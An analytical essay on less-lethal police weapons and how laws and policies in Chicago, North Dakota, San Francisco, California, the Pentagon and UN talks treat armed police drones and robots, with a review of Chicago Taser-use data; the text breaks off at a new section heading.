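# Lessons from less-lethal police weapons for machines authorized to use force

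## Less-lethal weapons and the machines that carry them

A less-lethal weapon is meant to stop or control a person with a lower risk of death than a firearm. Police and prison officers have carried pepper spray, tear gas, and rubber and plastic rounds for decades. Since the 1990s they have also carried the Taser, an electric-shock weapon. Its maker says more than 18,000 law enforcement agencies used it by 2025. Marketers still use the older name, "non-lethal weapon", although people sometimes die after police use these weapons on them.

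Drones and ground robots can now carry the same weapons, so police chiefs, prison administrators and legislators have to decide whether a machine that a distant person steers or software directs may use such force on people. There is very little record of machines doing this, so any sensible forecast has to start with the long record of officers doing it, which includes figures on how often they use such force, on whom and with what injuries.

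### What the weapons do to a body

A Taser fires small barbed darts on thin wires. Once two darts have lodged in skin or clothing, pulses of current (about 19 a second in a typical model) run between them through the body and make the muscles contract, so that the person loses voluntary control. On many models the two darts spread by about a foot for every seven feet they travel, and they must land at least four inches apart to work, so the distance to the person affects whether a shot succeeds. The newest model fires its darts one at a time, at up to 45 feet. An officer can also press the device directly against someone, which is called a drive stun and hurts but does not incapacitate. Part of the danger is injury from falling, because a person whose muscles lock while running on asphalt or standing on a roof cannot break the fall.

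Irritants are chemicals that cause pain in the eyes, skin and airways. Pepper spray contains an extract of hot peppers, PAVA is a synthetic relative of that extract, and tear gas is usually a compound called CS. Pepper spray must reach the eyes, nose or mouth to have its full effect, and it does little on clothing. Tear gas spreads through a room and affects everyone in it, so police use it to drive people out of buildings, but it is poorly suited to targeting one person.

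Kinetic projectiles are rubber, plastic, sponge or beanbag rounds that hurt by blunt impact. Their effect depends heavily on where they land. A round that bruises a thigh can blind or kill if it strikes the head, and the neck and abdomen are vulnerable too. The pepperball, a hard-shelled paintball filled with irritant powder or liquid, is both a kinetic projectile and a chemical irritant, since it hurts on impact and then releases its contents.

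Restraint devices are the newest group. The best known is the BolaWrap, made by the American company Wrap Technologies. HSToday's *Wrap and Mithril Defense Showcase Drone-to-Human Interdiction Testing*, a company release, describes it as an eight-foot Kevlar cord that wraps around a person's legs or arms from 10 to 25 feet away. Wrap states that it "does not cause pain, serious injury, or death". This vendor's claim is more plausible for the cord itself than for the fall that may follow when it stops someone's legs in mid-stride.

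### How police rules match force to resistance

Police rules commonly tie the force an officer may use to what the other person is doing. The Chicago Police Department's *De-escalation, Response to Resistance, and Use of Force* (2026), a draft order of 30 June 2026 meant to replace a 2023 version, does this with a scale. Each step keeps the earlier options and adds more.

| Category | What the person does | What the step adds |
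| --- | --- | --- |
| Cooperative person | Complies without physical force | Police presence, persuasion, instructions, warnings |
| Passive resister | Fails to comply, without moving | Grips and escort holds; pressure on joints and sensitive points; painful sound from an acoustic device, with high-level approval; pepper spray in a few cases, also with approval |
| Active resister | Pulls away, flails or runs | Open-handed stunning blows, pepper spray more generally, takedowns, police dogs, Taser darts |
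| Assailant | Uses or threatens force likely to injure someone, including himself or herself | Punches and kicks, batons, kinetic projectiles |
| Assailant who poses an imminent threat to life | Threatens an officer or another person with death or great bodily harm | Firearms and other deadly force |

Each of these steps sets the maximum force an officer may use. The force must still be objectively reasonable, necessary and proportional, and the officer must reduce it as resistance falls.

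The Chicago Police Department sets different thresholds for different less-lethal weapons. Officers may use a Taser on a person who runs from an arrest, subject to further limits in a separate order, but they may fire a kinetic projectile only at a person who is likely to hurt someone. Describing a drone's weapon only as "less-lethal" therefore leaves it largely unclear when the drone may fire. Where the weapon is aimed also matters, because the department counts an intentional baton blow to the head or neck as deadly force.

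Chicago's list of options includes neither a tether nor a drone. The department defines force as physical contact by one of its members, "either directly or through the use of equipment", to compel compliance. That presumably covers a drone that an officer flies. But the definition assumes that a member of the department is acting, so it is a poor fit for a machine that picks its own target.

To use the scale, someone also has to interpret the person's behavior correctly. Chicago's officers must consider whether a person who ignores an order is deaf, ill, drunk, in crisis or unable to understand English. An officer at the scene can come closer, slow down or let a colleague try. A remote operator has a camera and perhaps a loudspeaker. An autonomous machine would have to make the judgment in software.

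### Who decides to fire

Machines differ in how much of the work they leave to people, and for present purposes three degrees of control are enough.

- **Remotely operated.** A person at a distance steers the machine and fires its weapon. Wrap's drone payload, described below, works this way.
- **Human-approved.** The machine finds or tracks the target, and a person must approve each use of force. The AI-aimed turret at a checkpoint in Hebron, in the West Bank, is the usual example.
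- **Autonomous.** Once someone has activated it, the machine selects the person and applies force without a further human decision. A patrol robot that sprayed irritant at anyone it detected in a closed area would qualify.

That last example is hypothetical, but most of its parts are on the market. *Regulating Police Robots*, by Isaacs, Friedman and Heydari, describes robots that patrol without supervision and others whose software detects a person in a restricted area. New York's police announced that one such patrol robot, the Knightscope K5, would work in the Times Square subway station. Adding a payload and a rule for triggering it would turn a robot like that into an autonomous weapon.

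Isaacs and colleagues grade autonomy more finely than this. An operator may steer everything, get help with avoiding collisions or gripping objects, send the robot to a place and watch in case they need to override it, or give it only a goal. They also point out that one robot can operate at several of these levels at once, depending on the task. This often causes confusion. A drone that flies itself to an address and then waits for an officer to aim and fire is autonomous in navigation but remotely operated in its use of force. Control over the decision to fire is what matters when deciding whether to permit force.

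### Dallas, 2016

Police in Dallas, Texas, set a precedent for lethal force in 2016 when they killed a suspect with a robot that was not built as a weapon. On the night of 7 July, Micah Johnson opened fire on police officers at a protest, killing five and wounding seven. Police cornered him in a building, and hours of negotiation and gunfire followed. The police chief, David Brown, then told the department's tactical team to find a way to end the standoff without exposing more officers. The team used a remote-controlled bomb-disposal robot to place a pound of C-4 explosive behind a wall next to Johnson, and the blast killed him. *An Apparent First in U.S. Law Enforcement Use of Unmanned Ground Vehicles* (James, 2016), a Congressional Research Service briefing, noted reports that American police had never before used a ground robot to kill a suspect. A grand jury declined to charge the officers,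 according to AP's *No Charges for Officers Involved In Death of Dallas Sniper* (2018).

Experts quoted in the briefing disagreed about what Dallas meant. One argued that the further an officer is from the force and its consequences, the easier the tactic becomes to use. Others replied that circumstances that justify deadly force justify it in nearly any form, and that the robot differed little from a sniper's rifle. Both views can be right, because the second is a strong defense of this killing but doesn't address how many more uses will follow. That concern applies even more to less-lethal weapons, because the rules allow them in much more ordinary encounters.

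*A New York City Councilmember has proposed the first bill* (Wood, 2021) describes a second case, in which police in Dixmont, Maine, sent the same type of robot, with the same type of explosive, to the home of a man in a mental health crisis who had been shooting at their armored vehicle. The house collapsed, but the man survived.

Dallas also shows that a machine's intended purpose is a poor guide to its eventual use. The Congressional Research Service reported that the US Department of Defense had passed 479 bomb-disposal robots to police agencies between 2006 and 2014. Any of those agencies could in principle improvise as Dallas did. Allowing police to own a robot is a separate decision from allowing them to arm it, and a rule that covered only purpose-built armed robots would not have applied to the one case in which American police killed a man this way.

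### What exists in late 2026

Robots that deliver gas are the least novel of the less-lethal machines. When a suspect has barricaded himself in a building, a robot can carry in the canister so that an officer doesn't have to. In 2016 the Congressional Research Service mentioned robots fitted for tear gas and for flash and smoke grenades, and Isaacs and colleagues report that police outside the United States have used robots with pepper spray, tear gas and paintballs. Neither mention includes the number of uses or injuries, so they are evidence that the practice exists but not of how safe it is.

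Armed drones are newer and build on "drone as first responder" programs, in which police launch a drone toward an emergency call so that it arrives before any officer. Chula Vista, California, started such a program in 2018, and its drones, which only observe, had answered more than 16,000 calls by about 2023. On 17 October 2025, Wrap announced the MERLIN-Interdictor, a payload that would let such drones fire tethers. Police Magazine's *Wrap Launches DFR Interdiction Solution with a Focus on Non-Lethal Response* (2025), which reprints the company's release, describes a unit that fits other manufacturers' drones and holds six BolaWrap cassettes. In Wrap's account of a deployment, the operator watches the scene, decides whether to intervene and fires the tether remotely.

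It is unclear how far the product has got or whether it has been used on a suspect. Wrap opened pre-orders in November 2025 for a refundable $100 deposit, with shipping estimated for the second quarter of 2026. The company tested the payload on a simulated shooter in Austin, Texas, with Mithril Defense, a firm developing drones to confront attackers in schools. The release on that test, carried by HSToday, includes a claim of a "consistent deployment success rate" but no figure.

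Wrap's scenarios are more informative than its test because they show the range of people the company has in mind. They include a school shooter, a man raising a gun toward bystanders, a barricaded suspect who flees, and a suicidal person on a bridge. Police might well have shot the first two. Nobody should shoot the person on the bridge, and the Chicago Police Department forbids deadly force against people who threaten only themselves. In that scenario the tether adds a use of force instead of replacing a shooting. Its benefit is also doubtful. Wrap says it would gain two or three seconds, but binding a person's limbs at the edge of a drop could just as easily cause the fall.

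Axon, the Taser's manufacturer, announced a drone with a Taser in 2022 and then paused the project.

Police have also used machines to take weapons away from people. In 2016 the Los Angeles County Sheriff's Department used a robot to disarm a barricaded hostage-taker. On 18 June 2026, deputies in Sacramento County, California, disarmed a man with a drone. CBS News' *Sacramento County deputies use drone to disarm suspect in standoff* describes their search for a wanted parolee who had reportedly been seen with a firearm and was not answering negotiators. A drone found him in the corner of a garage, holding a knife. Deputies attached a strong magnet to the drone, flew it to his hand and pulled the knife away, then took him into custody safely.

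This case shows police drones at close to their best, and it involved no less-lethal weapon. It also shows how hard it can be to judge through a camera where someone falls on a scale of resistance. Deputies thought the man was playing dead or lying in wait, but Bindman reported in *Calif. officers attach magnet to drone, disarm suspect inside home* that he was apparently unconscious. An unconscious man is not resisting, but a man waiting in ambush with a knife is arguably an assailant, against whom Chicago's scale would allow kinetic projectiles. The deputies did not need to know which he was to use a drone with a magnet, but they would have needed to know to use one with a launcher.

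Human operators controlled the machines in Dallas and Sacramento County, and a person fires Wrap's payload. None of the police cases described here is a confirmed autonomous use of force on a person, but this does not rule out such use in other cases.

US law does little to stop police from arming drones. Guariglia (2026) argues in *Lawmakers Must Act Now to Prevent Armed Police Drones*, written for the digital-rights group EFF, that whether police arm their drones currently depends more on manufacturers' ethical commitments than on legislation. EFF campaigns against armed police robots, so this is an advocate's reading.

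### Available, visible, or called "non-lethal"

People arguing about arming machines often conflate three things that can vary separately: whether the weapon is available, whether people can see it, and what its supporters call it.

A weapon's availability affects whoever might use it. An officer with a Taser may fire it when, without one, the officer would have drawn a gun, wrestled the suspect, or kept talking. The weapon's visibility affects the suspect, who may surrender at the sight of it or may become more aggressive, as the weapons effect hypothesis predicts. The label can affect people who never meet the suspect, such as a legislator reading a bill or a chief approving a purchase, and perhaps also an operator who has heard that the device cannot kill.

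With machines, the three separate easily. A drone high over a street may carry a tether that nobody below can see. A robot with an empty launcher displays a weapon it cannot use. A city council can vote on "non-lethal drones" before anyone has built one. People also use the word loosely. Police Magazine, for example, uses "non-lethal" in its headline about Wrap's payload and "less-lethal" in the photo caption underneath.

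Most research concerns a weapon's availability or visibility. Studies that compare a police force before and after it issues Tasers, or shifts with and without them, measure the effect of availability, and usually of visibility too, since officers tend to wear Tasers in plain view. Laboratory experiments that show people a weapon, or a picture of one, measure the effect of visibility alone. Neither design varies the weapon's name. A direct test of the label would give two groups the same weapon and the same injury figures, tell one group that the weapon is "non-lethal" and the other that it is "less-lethal", and compare what each group was willing to authorize.

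Without many tests of that kind, the case against the label is mostly an inference that the word helps get a weapon approved and that officers who have the weapon then use force more often. Police records can support or undermine the second claim, but the first needs evidence from the people who approve weapons. Applying police findings to machines also requires care, because a study of officers with Tasers on their belts is a better guide to a robot that people recognize as armed than to a drone whose weapon they never see.

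## Checking what the word "non-lethal" permits

A rule for armed machines has to say which weapons it covers, and several drafters have limited theirs to "lethal" ones. Other weapons may then have no machine-specific rules at all, rather than lighter ones, because the drafters wrote only about deadly force and left the rest to whatever general policy the police already had. The amendments to a few of these texts show how much the word can affect what a rule covers.

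### North Dakota, 2015

The North Dakota Legislative Assembly's *House Bill No. 1328* (2015) was mostly about surveillance. Its sponsor, Representative Rick Becker, wanted police to get a warrant before they used a drone to look for evidence. But the bill also had a clause on weapons. A marked-up copy shows that the clause originally barred state agencies from authorizing a drone armed with "any lethal or nonlethal weapons", and that it listed firearms, pepper spray, bean bag guns, mace and sound-based weapons. Legislators cut "or nonlethal" and the whole list, so the enacted clause bars law enforcement agencies from authorizing a drone "armed with any lethal weapons".

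*N.D. Allows Less-Lethal Weapons on L.E. UAVs* (2015), a short report on the police news site Officer.com, gives Becker's account that Bruce Burkett of the North Dakota Peace Officer's Association had urged the amendment. Route Fifty's *North Dakota* (2015) called the outcome an apparent "case of unintended consequences". The legislators, who passed the bill 78 to 14 in the House and 29 to 17 in the Senate, may not have intended it, but that is harder to believe of the association that asked for the change.

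The Act forbids lethal weapons on drones and does not mention other weapons. Strictly, it does not give police the power to put less-lethal weapons on drones, although both outlets reported that they now could. Still, a police lawyer could reasonably read the amendment as permission, because legislators removed pepper spray and bean bag guns from a list of banned weapons.

The Act also leaves "lethal" out of the five terms it defines, so it's unclear whether a weapon that rarely kills counts as lethal. It requires police to document the duration, flight path and mission objectives of surveillance flights, but doesn't require them to document a weapon's discharge, even one that delivers an electric shock.

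### San Francisco, 2022

San Francisco's rule exists because a 2021 California law, AB 481, requires police to get approval from their local elected body to acquire or use certain military-style equipment, including robots. The police department's first draft policy did not address whether robots could use force. According to Mission Local (2022), a San Francisco news site, Aaron Peskin, a member of the city's Board of Supervisors, added a sentence: "Robots shall not be used as a Use of Force against any person." A week later the police replaced it with language that allowed robots as a deadly force option when lives were at imminent risk and the risk outweighed any other option. Peskin accepted this, saying the police had made the case that lethal force might sometimes be the only option.

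When the full board took up the policy on 29 November, members first tightened the wording, according to the San Francisco Board of Supervisors' *Ordinance No. 257-22* (2022), so that officers had to try the alternatives or conclude that these would fail, and only three senior commanders could authorize a killing. The board passed that version 8 to 3. A week later, after a demonstration outside City Hall, it replaced the wording with one sentence: "Robots will not be used as a deadly force option." The final vote, on 13 December, was 10 to 1. The Associated Press' *San Francisco supervisors bar police robots from using deadly force for now* (2022) reported that the board also sent the issue back to a committee, but the police department's report for 2025 still links to the 2023 version as the approved policy.

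The December vote reversed the November vote on deadly force, but it did not restore Peskin's first sentence, which also covered force short of deadly force. The robot clause lost that coverage during a public argument about killing. The San Francisco Police Department's *Law Enforcement Equipment Policy* (2023) lets officers use ground robots for "criminal apprehensions", critical incidents and warrants, among other things. The clause does not prohibit using a robot to spray someone during any of these.

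Other parts of the law probably would, at least for a while. AB 481 lists "weaponized aircraft, vessels, or vehicles of any kind" as a separate category, and the department states that it has none. Police also need the board's approval before they use existing equipment for a purpose or in a manner it hasn't approved. This requirement protects people from less-lethal robots better than the famous sentence does, because attaching a pepperball launcher to a bomb-disposal robot would arguably require a new vote.

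The board would then be voting on a weapon that it has already approved under a mild description. The equipment policy gives the purpose of both flashbang grenades and pepperballs as "De-escalation tool not likely to inflict serious injury". The San Francisco Police Department's *Law Enforcement Equipment Policy 2025 Annual Report* (2026) lists one use of pepperballs in 2025, with non-life-threatening injuries to suspects and an open investigation. This record doesn't prove the description wrong. But "de-escalation tool" expresses a hope about what a projectile launcher will do, and a supervisor who reads the phrase in a request for an armed robot may mistake it for a finding about the weapon's effects.

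### California's vetoed ban, 2024

California legislators proposed a ban on armed robots that would have applied even if the weapon was called "non-lethal". CalMatters' *AB 2681* (2024) reproduces the successive texts of the bill, which would have made it an offense to make, modify, sell, transfer or operate a robot equipped with a weapon. The bill defined a weapon as a device "specifically designed to threaten or cause death, incapacitation, or great bodily injury", and its examples included stun guns, irritants and kinetic projectiles as well as firearms and explosives. The penalty was a small fine of $100 to $2,000, down from a maximum of $25,000 in the first version.

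Once the weapons were settled, the debate turned to exemptions. One intermediate version exempted any "governmental entity", which would have covered every police force in the state. The final version narrowed this exemption to the US Department of Defense and its units, with separate exceptions for defense contractors, academic researchers, film props and supervised robot competitions. Police had no general exemption, but government officials could use armed robots to dispose of explosives, or to destroy property when someone faced an imminent, deadly threat.

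Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 22 September 2024. Newsom (2024) supported its aim but objected that it would prohibit "beneficial law enforcement use". He gave the example of an armed suspect barricaded in a building, where police sometimes use "remotely operated robots to deploy less-lethal force" to drive the suspect out or protect officers.

This is a reasonable objection to the bill as written, because police do use robots this way and the bill would have stopped them. But the example involves only a remotely operated machine, an armed suspect and a building that officers would otherwise have to enter. An exemption for that case would have met the objection. Because a governor can't rewrite a bill, the veto also blocked the prohibition on everything else, including privately owned robots with guns and autonomous machines with Tasers. The earlier exemption for all government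 bodies would presumably have satisfied Newsom too, but the bill would then have let police mount any weapon and set no conditions.

### The Pentagon's directive

The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), known as Directive 3000.09, is the US military's main rule on autonomous weapons. It uses the word "non-lethal" more carefully than the civilian texts do, and it covers "lethal or non-lethal, kinetic or non-kinetic, force". An autonomous weapon normally needs the approval of three senior officials before formal development and again before the military fields it. Four kinds of system can skip this review, and the wording of those exceptions determines what "non-lethal" permits.

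Only one of them depends on the word "non-lethal". It covers autonomous weapons that apply "non-lethal, non-kinetic force against materiel targets" (equipment and other objects). All three conditions must hold. A system that jams an enemy drone's radio would qualify, and an earlier version from the Department of Defense gave electronic attack as an example. A system that fires baton rounds at the drone would not qualify, because baton rounds are kinetic. Nor would a system that releases tear gas on a person, however mild the gas, because a person is not materiel.

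Two more exceptions cover operator-supervised weapons that defend bases, crewed platforms, and remotely piloted or autonomous vehicles, but these too apply only to materiel targets. So an autonomous machine designed to use a Taser on people needs the same senior approval as one designed to shoot them. The officials could approve either.

The last exception exempts semi-autonomous weapons from the review, whether they are lethal or non-lethal. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* quotes the directive's definition of such a weapon as one that engages only "individual targets or specific target groups" that an operator has selected. This is close to a human-approved machine, but an operator can select a whole group at once. The directive's examples are military formations, such as a particular flight of enemy aircraft, and according to Just Security,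 it is unclear how tightly defined a group must be. Unless its rules explicitly require a person to approve each use of force, a police department that borrowed the phrase might let an operator approve "the people at the barricade" once and leave the machine to pick individuals.

A semi-autonomous weapon can skip the review, though, only if it has no mode meant for autonomous use, and that condition is worth copying. Some weapons can already do everything from finding a target to striking it, and only military policy keeps an operator in charge. If a police rule depended only on how a department planned to operate a machine, the department could buy it as one that needs human approval and later change a setting to remove that requirement.

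The directive binds only the Department of Defense and its components, so it does not govern a city police force, even one that received its robots from the Pentagon. Its central standard, "appropriate levels of human judgment", has no formal definition. In 2026 the White House ordered the Pentagon to review and update the directive within 90 days, so the 2023 text may no longer be current.

### "Lethal" in the UN talks

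Diplomats have discussed autonomous weapons in Geneva for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty on weapons of war. Their subject is *lethal* autonomous weapons systems, so on a plain reading the talks don't cover a machine that chooses people and gives them electric shocks.

The Congressional Research Service (2026) wrote in March that international forums had no agreed definition of autonomous weapon systems. Lundgren and Wood (2026), in *Defining Autonomous Weapon Systems*, report that the UN's expert group had settled on one by November. It covers systems that are "capable of" finding, choosing and attacking a target "in a way that results in loss of life" without a human operator stepping in.

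Whether that definition covers a drone with a Taser depends on how literally one reads "capable of". Kinetic projectiles sometimes kill, so a machine that fires them is capable of causing death. But a government that wanted to exempt such machines could argue that death is a rare accident with this weapon, and that the definition concerns systems that kill in normal use. Both readings seem defensible, so the definition is least clear for the machines that police are most likely to buy.

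Lundgren and Wood think the definition is far too broad. They give the example of a system that intercepts missiles. It aims only at objects, but if the debris falls on a town, it has engaged a target in a way that results in loss of life. The same interceptor can therefore be deadly or not depending on where someone uses it.

Lundgren and Wood propose a base definition that doesn't mention lethality. It covers any machine-based weapon system that, if working properly, can identify, select and engage targets once someone has activated it, without further human input at the time. It applies to lethal and less-lethal weapons, whether aimed at people or objects. They leave lethality and target type out because they think tying the definition to one type of use would prejudge later debates. Drafters then add narrower terms for the systems they want to regulate. Lundgren and Wood take no side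 on which systems governments should allow.

That seems right, and the UN talks are a fair illustration. Because their subject has "lethal" in its name, a delegate who wants to discuss whether a machine may tear-gas people on its own must first argue that the topic belongs on the agenda. With a neutral definition, delegates could discuss the question and then decide that such machines deserve looser rules.

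### Design, capability and use

Some of the confusion in these texts arises because "lethal" can describe what a weapon's makers intended, what the weapon can do, or what someone does with it in a particular case.

The Pentagon's separate policy on non-lethal weapons defines them by their intended effects. The Federation of American Scientists' *DoD Policy on Non-Lethal Weapons, and Other New Directives* quotes it as covering weapons "intended to have relatively reversible effects". AB 2681 also used a design test, although it set a much lower threshold. A design test is practical because a buyer can apply it before signing a contract, but equipment can be used in ways its designers did not intend. Oakland's police considered a device called a PAN disruptor, which mounts on a robot and uses a blank shotgun shell to blast a bomb with pressurized water. They acknowledged that they could load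 it with live rounds in an emergency. San Francisco's police own two disruptors of this kind. These devices are designed for bomb disposal, as was the robot that police used to kill Micah Johnson in Dallas.

A capability test, such as the UN group's wording, would cover the disruptor and the baton round. It would also cover many things that nobody means to regulate as deadly weapons, since a heavy robot can kill someone by knocking them down a staircase.

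San Francisco's sentence judges a robot by how it is used. Because it forbids robots "as a deadly force option", it would have applied in Dallas whatever the robot's original purpose. Chicago's police rules apply the same test to officers, counting an intentional baton blow to the head as deadly force. But this test is little help to a council deciding on a purchase, because the use hasn't happened yet. It also handles accidents badly, since an operator who fires a pepperball to stop a man, and blinds or kills him, may never have chosen deadly force.

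Lundgren and Wood raise a related problem with definitions that depend on a weapon's purpose in a particular deployment. Under such a definition, an autonomous drone carrying missiles on a reconnaissance flight would not be an autonomous weapon during that flight, even though its commanders could switch it to attack halfway through. They also point out that an insurgent who rams a gate with a self-driving car has used the car as a weapon without turning all self-driving cars into weapons. Police rules should therefore decide whether a department may own a machine by what it is built or fitted to do, and which level of force it counts as by what an operator does with it. Both tests are needed, because the first alone would not have covered the Dallas case and the second alone would let police buy the armed drone and argue about it afterwards.

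### The case for the label

The label "non-lethal" reflects a real distinction, though drafters have used it badly. A rifle is much more likely to kill than pepper spray, so it would be strange for a law to treat a robot carrying one exactly like a robot carrying the other. Such a law could also get people killed. If police can't send a robot with gas into a house where an armed man is hiding, they may send officers with guns, and the man may shoot or be shot. This is the best argument for Newsom's veto, and campaigners tend to underrate it.

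There is also a political argument for a narrow ban. North Dakota's bill became law after losing its ban on less-lethal weapons, while California's bill kept its ban and did not become law. Someone who cares most about preventing police drones with guns could fairly prefer North Dakota's result, because its narrower prohibition took effect.

But a difference in risk is a reason to set a different threshold, and these texts mostly set none. Chicago's scale for officers, by contrast, covers both pepper spray and firearms and is far stricter about firearms, whereas North Dakota's rule does not cover non-lethal weapons.

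Newsom's argument also works only where the robot replaces something worse, as it would with the armed man in the house. It doesn't apply to the suicidal person on a bridge in Wrap's sales material, because nobody was going to shoot that person. The size of the benefit depends on how often each situation arises and how badly each weapon injures people, neither of which can be determined from a definition.

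### Reading one clause against particular machines

A good way to test a draft is to list specific machines and check whether the text would prohibit each one. Under North Dakota's clause, a law enforcement agency "may not authorize the use of" an unmanned aerial vehicle "armed with any lethal weapons". The table tests this clause against machines from the cases above and a few hypothetical ones, first as enacted and then with the words "or nonlethal" restored.

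| Machine | Barred as enacted? | Barred with "or nonlethal" restored? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Police drone with a handgun | Yes | Yes |
| Police drone with a bean bag gun | Almost certainly not, since legislators deleted this weapon from the list | Yes |
| Police drone with a Taser | Probably not, though the Act does not define "lethal" | Yes |
| Police drone with Wrap's tether | No | Probably, if a court accepts that a tether is a weapon |
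| Autonomous police drone that sprays people with irritant | No | Yes |
| Police drone with a magnet, as in Sacramento County | No | Probably not, since a magnet is hardly a weapon |
| Ground robot with explosives, as in Dallas | No, because it does not fly | No |
| Security company's drone with pepper spray, flown without police authorization | No, because the clause binds only law enforcement agencies | No |

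The most surprising entry is Dallas, where the weapon was lethal but the ban on lethal weapons would not apply because the machine was not "aerial". Restoring the deleted words would not change that. California's definition of a robotic device would have covered the Dallas machine, because it included machines that move on the ground as well as those that fly.

The clause allows the autonomous drone with irritant for a different reason. It doesn't cover who decides to fire, so it treats a drone that an officer steers the same as one that picks its own targets. Restoring "or nonlethal" would make both illegal, including a small drone that an officer flies into a house to release tear gas near an armed man, which is the aerial version of the use that Newsom wanted to protect. To allow that drone but forbid one that chooses its own targets, a drafter needs to add a second sentence about who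 must approve each discharge.

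## Estimating how often the weapon will be used

Newsom's defense of police robots depends on the robot replacing something worse. A useful forecast therefore has to separate substitution, where the new weapon replaces other force an officer would have used, from added use, where nobody would have used force without the weapon. If a police force reports a thousand uses of a new weapon, the meaning of that number depends heavily on how many were substitutions and how many were added uses.

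Some agencies record a use whenever an officer draws or aims the weapon, while others record one only when an officer fires it or presses it against someone.

### A cheaper option between hands and guns

Ba and Grogger (2018), in *The Introduction of Tasers and Police Use of Force*, present a simple model of how an officer chooses a level of force when making an arrest. The officer can use no force (just talking), a low level such as grabbing the person, or a high level such as using a firearm. The officer weighs the time each option takes, the risk of getting hurt, the risk of hurting the suspect (which the officer may only partly care about) and the risk of being punished afterwards. The officer then picks the option with the smallest total burden, which changes from talking to hands to a gun as the suspect resists more.

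A Taser adds an option in the middle. Here is an example with made-up costs:

| Resistance | Talking | Hands | Firearm | Taser |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mild: argues and stalls | 3 | 5 | 40 | 4 |
| Moderate: pulls away and struggles | 9 | 7 | 40 | 5 |
| Severe: advances with a knife | 50 | 30 | 20 | 12 |

Without a Taser, the officer talks to the first person, grabs the second and shoots the third. With one, the officer still talks to the first but uses the Taser on the other two. This is pure substitution, because the officer uses force on the same two people either way but no longer shoots one of them.

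Suppose the Taser's figure falls by 2 in every row, perhaps because officers stop worrying about complaints. Its figure for the person who argues is then 2, which is lower than the figure for talking, so the officer uses it on all three people. If 1,000 encounters consist of 900 mild ones, 90 moderate and 10 severe, uses of force go from 100 to 1,000. Real officers differ and wouldn't all switch at once. But mild resistance is much more common than severe resistance, so a small drop in officers' reluctance to use the Taser can easily add more uses than there were shootings to prevent.

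Researchers use the term "lazy cop syndrome" for officers turning to a Taser too early instead of talking or using their hands. In the National Institute of Justice's *Police Use of Force, Tasers and Other Less-Lethal Weapons* (2011), a summary of a large study for the US Justice Department, Geoffrey Alpert and colleagues report comments from officers and trainers that hinted some officers might be doing this. Interviews can't show how common it is, and the best evidence on that comes from Chicago.

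### Chicago, 2010 to 2015

Until March 2010, the Chicago Police Department issued Tasers only to sergeants and field training officers. It then gave about 400 to patrol officers, aiming for one in every patrol car. Ba and Grogger used the officers' own reports of 36,112 incidents between 2005 and 2015 to estimate the effects of the new Tasers.

Ba and Grogger compared patrol officers with sergeants (a group in which they include field training officers), who had Tasers throughout. To separate the effect of the Tasers from everything else that happened in Chicago during those years, they subtracted the change among sergeants from the change among patrol officers. Patrol officers went from 2.59 incidents per 100 officers a month to 3.12, a rise of 0.53. Sergeants went from 1.62 to 1.87, a rise of 0.25. The difference, about 0.28, is the estimated effect of the Tasers. For sergeants, they counted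 only incidents with no patrol officer present, because before 2010 patrol officers may have called sergeants over specifically to bring a Taser.

The method assumes that without the new Tasers, the two groups would have changed by the same amount. Their trends in total force before 2010 gave no evidence against this assumption, but that doesn't guarantee it held later.

The estimates below are monthly incidents per 100 patrol officers. Ba and Grogger classified each incident by the most serious force used. "Intermediate" includes pepper spray, stunning blows and police dogs, and "major" includes punches, batons and kinetic projectiles.

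| Most serious force in the incident | Average before Tasers | Estimated effect, March 2010 to August 2012 | Estimated effect, September 2012 to 2015 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0.17 | −0.03 | −0.11 |
| Minor | 0.26 | −0.06 | −0.10 |
| Intermediate | 1.65 | −0.14 | −0.52 |
| Taser | 0.02 | +0.52 | +0.51 |
| Major | 0.45 | −0.02 | −0.14 |
| Firearm | 0.05 | +0.02 | −0.02 |
| All incidents | 2.59 | +0.28 | −0.38 |

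In the first period, total incidents rose by just over 10%, and a little more than half of the extra Taser incidents added to the total rather than replacing other incidents. For a department with 1,000 patrol officers, this would mean about 62 extra Taser incidents a year and 33 extra incidents overall. But the estimate of the total is imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval running from a 2% fall to a 23% rise. It is significant only at the 10% level. If Tasers had no effect, chance alone would produce an estimate at least this far from zero about one time in ten.

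Chicago's reporting rules may also exaggerate the added use. Officers didn't have to file a report if a suspect only ran away and they caught him with ordinary holds and without injury, but they did if they used a Taser on him. Some of the apparently new incidents may therefore have been chases that would previously have gone unreported.

In late 2012 the department bought a new model of Taser and required officers to recertify. By then the manufacturer had expanded its training to cover medical risks and officers' personal liability for excessive force. Ba and Grogger estimate that in the following years Tasers replaced both milder and harsher kinds of force, and that there were about 14% fewer total incidents than there would have been without Tasers.

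I would lean on this second estimate less than on the first.

Patrol officers used force about as often after they got Tasers as before (2.63 incidents per 100 officers a month, against 2.59). The fall appears only because sergeants' use of force rose from 1.62 to 2.03 over the same years, and the method assumes that patrol officers' use of force would have risen similarly without Tasers. But sergeants were retrained too. Between the two later periods, their Taser incidents fell by 0.29 and their intermediate force incidents rose by 0.29, so they may have used intermediate force in place of Tasers. If so, the rise in their use of force is poor evidence of what patrol officers would have done without Tasers.

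The raw figures for patrol officers are more informative. Their Taser incidents roughly halved after the retraining, from 0.55 to 0.26, and no other kind of force increased in their place. One would expect this if many earlier Taser uses had been unnecessary, although other changes in Chicago could have contributed.

Ba and Grogger found no evidence that Tasers reduced police use of firearms, and *The Introduction of Tasers and Police Use of Firearms*, a later paper on the same policy change, also found none. This does not show that Tasers made no difference, because firearm incidents were too rare, at 733 in eleven years, to give a precise estimate. For the years after retraining, the confidence interval includes both a modest rise in firearm incidents and the elimination of most of them.

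The share of incidents in which an officer was injured fell from a starting level of 32%, by 6.5 percentage points at first and by 4.5 points after the retraining. Suspect injuries did not change significantly, either per incident or in total. In the raw data, officers were injured in 16.5% of Taser incidents, 26% of incidents with intermediate force and 53.6% of those with major force, which may explain why they like the weapon. Suspects were injured in 36.9%, 22.3% and 41% of these incidents, respectively. The incidents differed in other ways, and the data don't show how severe the injuries were, but the rates are consistent with a model in which the person choosing the weapon gets most of the safety benefit.

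The racial makeup of the people involved didn't change significantly either. About three quarters of patrol officers' incidents involved at least one Black suspect before and after. When force is used more often and the shares stay the same, more Black people experience force even though the disparity looks unchanged.

### London's 800 shifts

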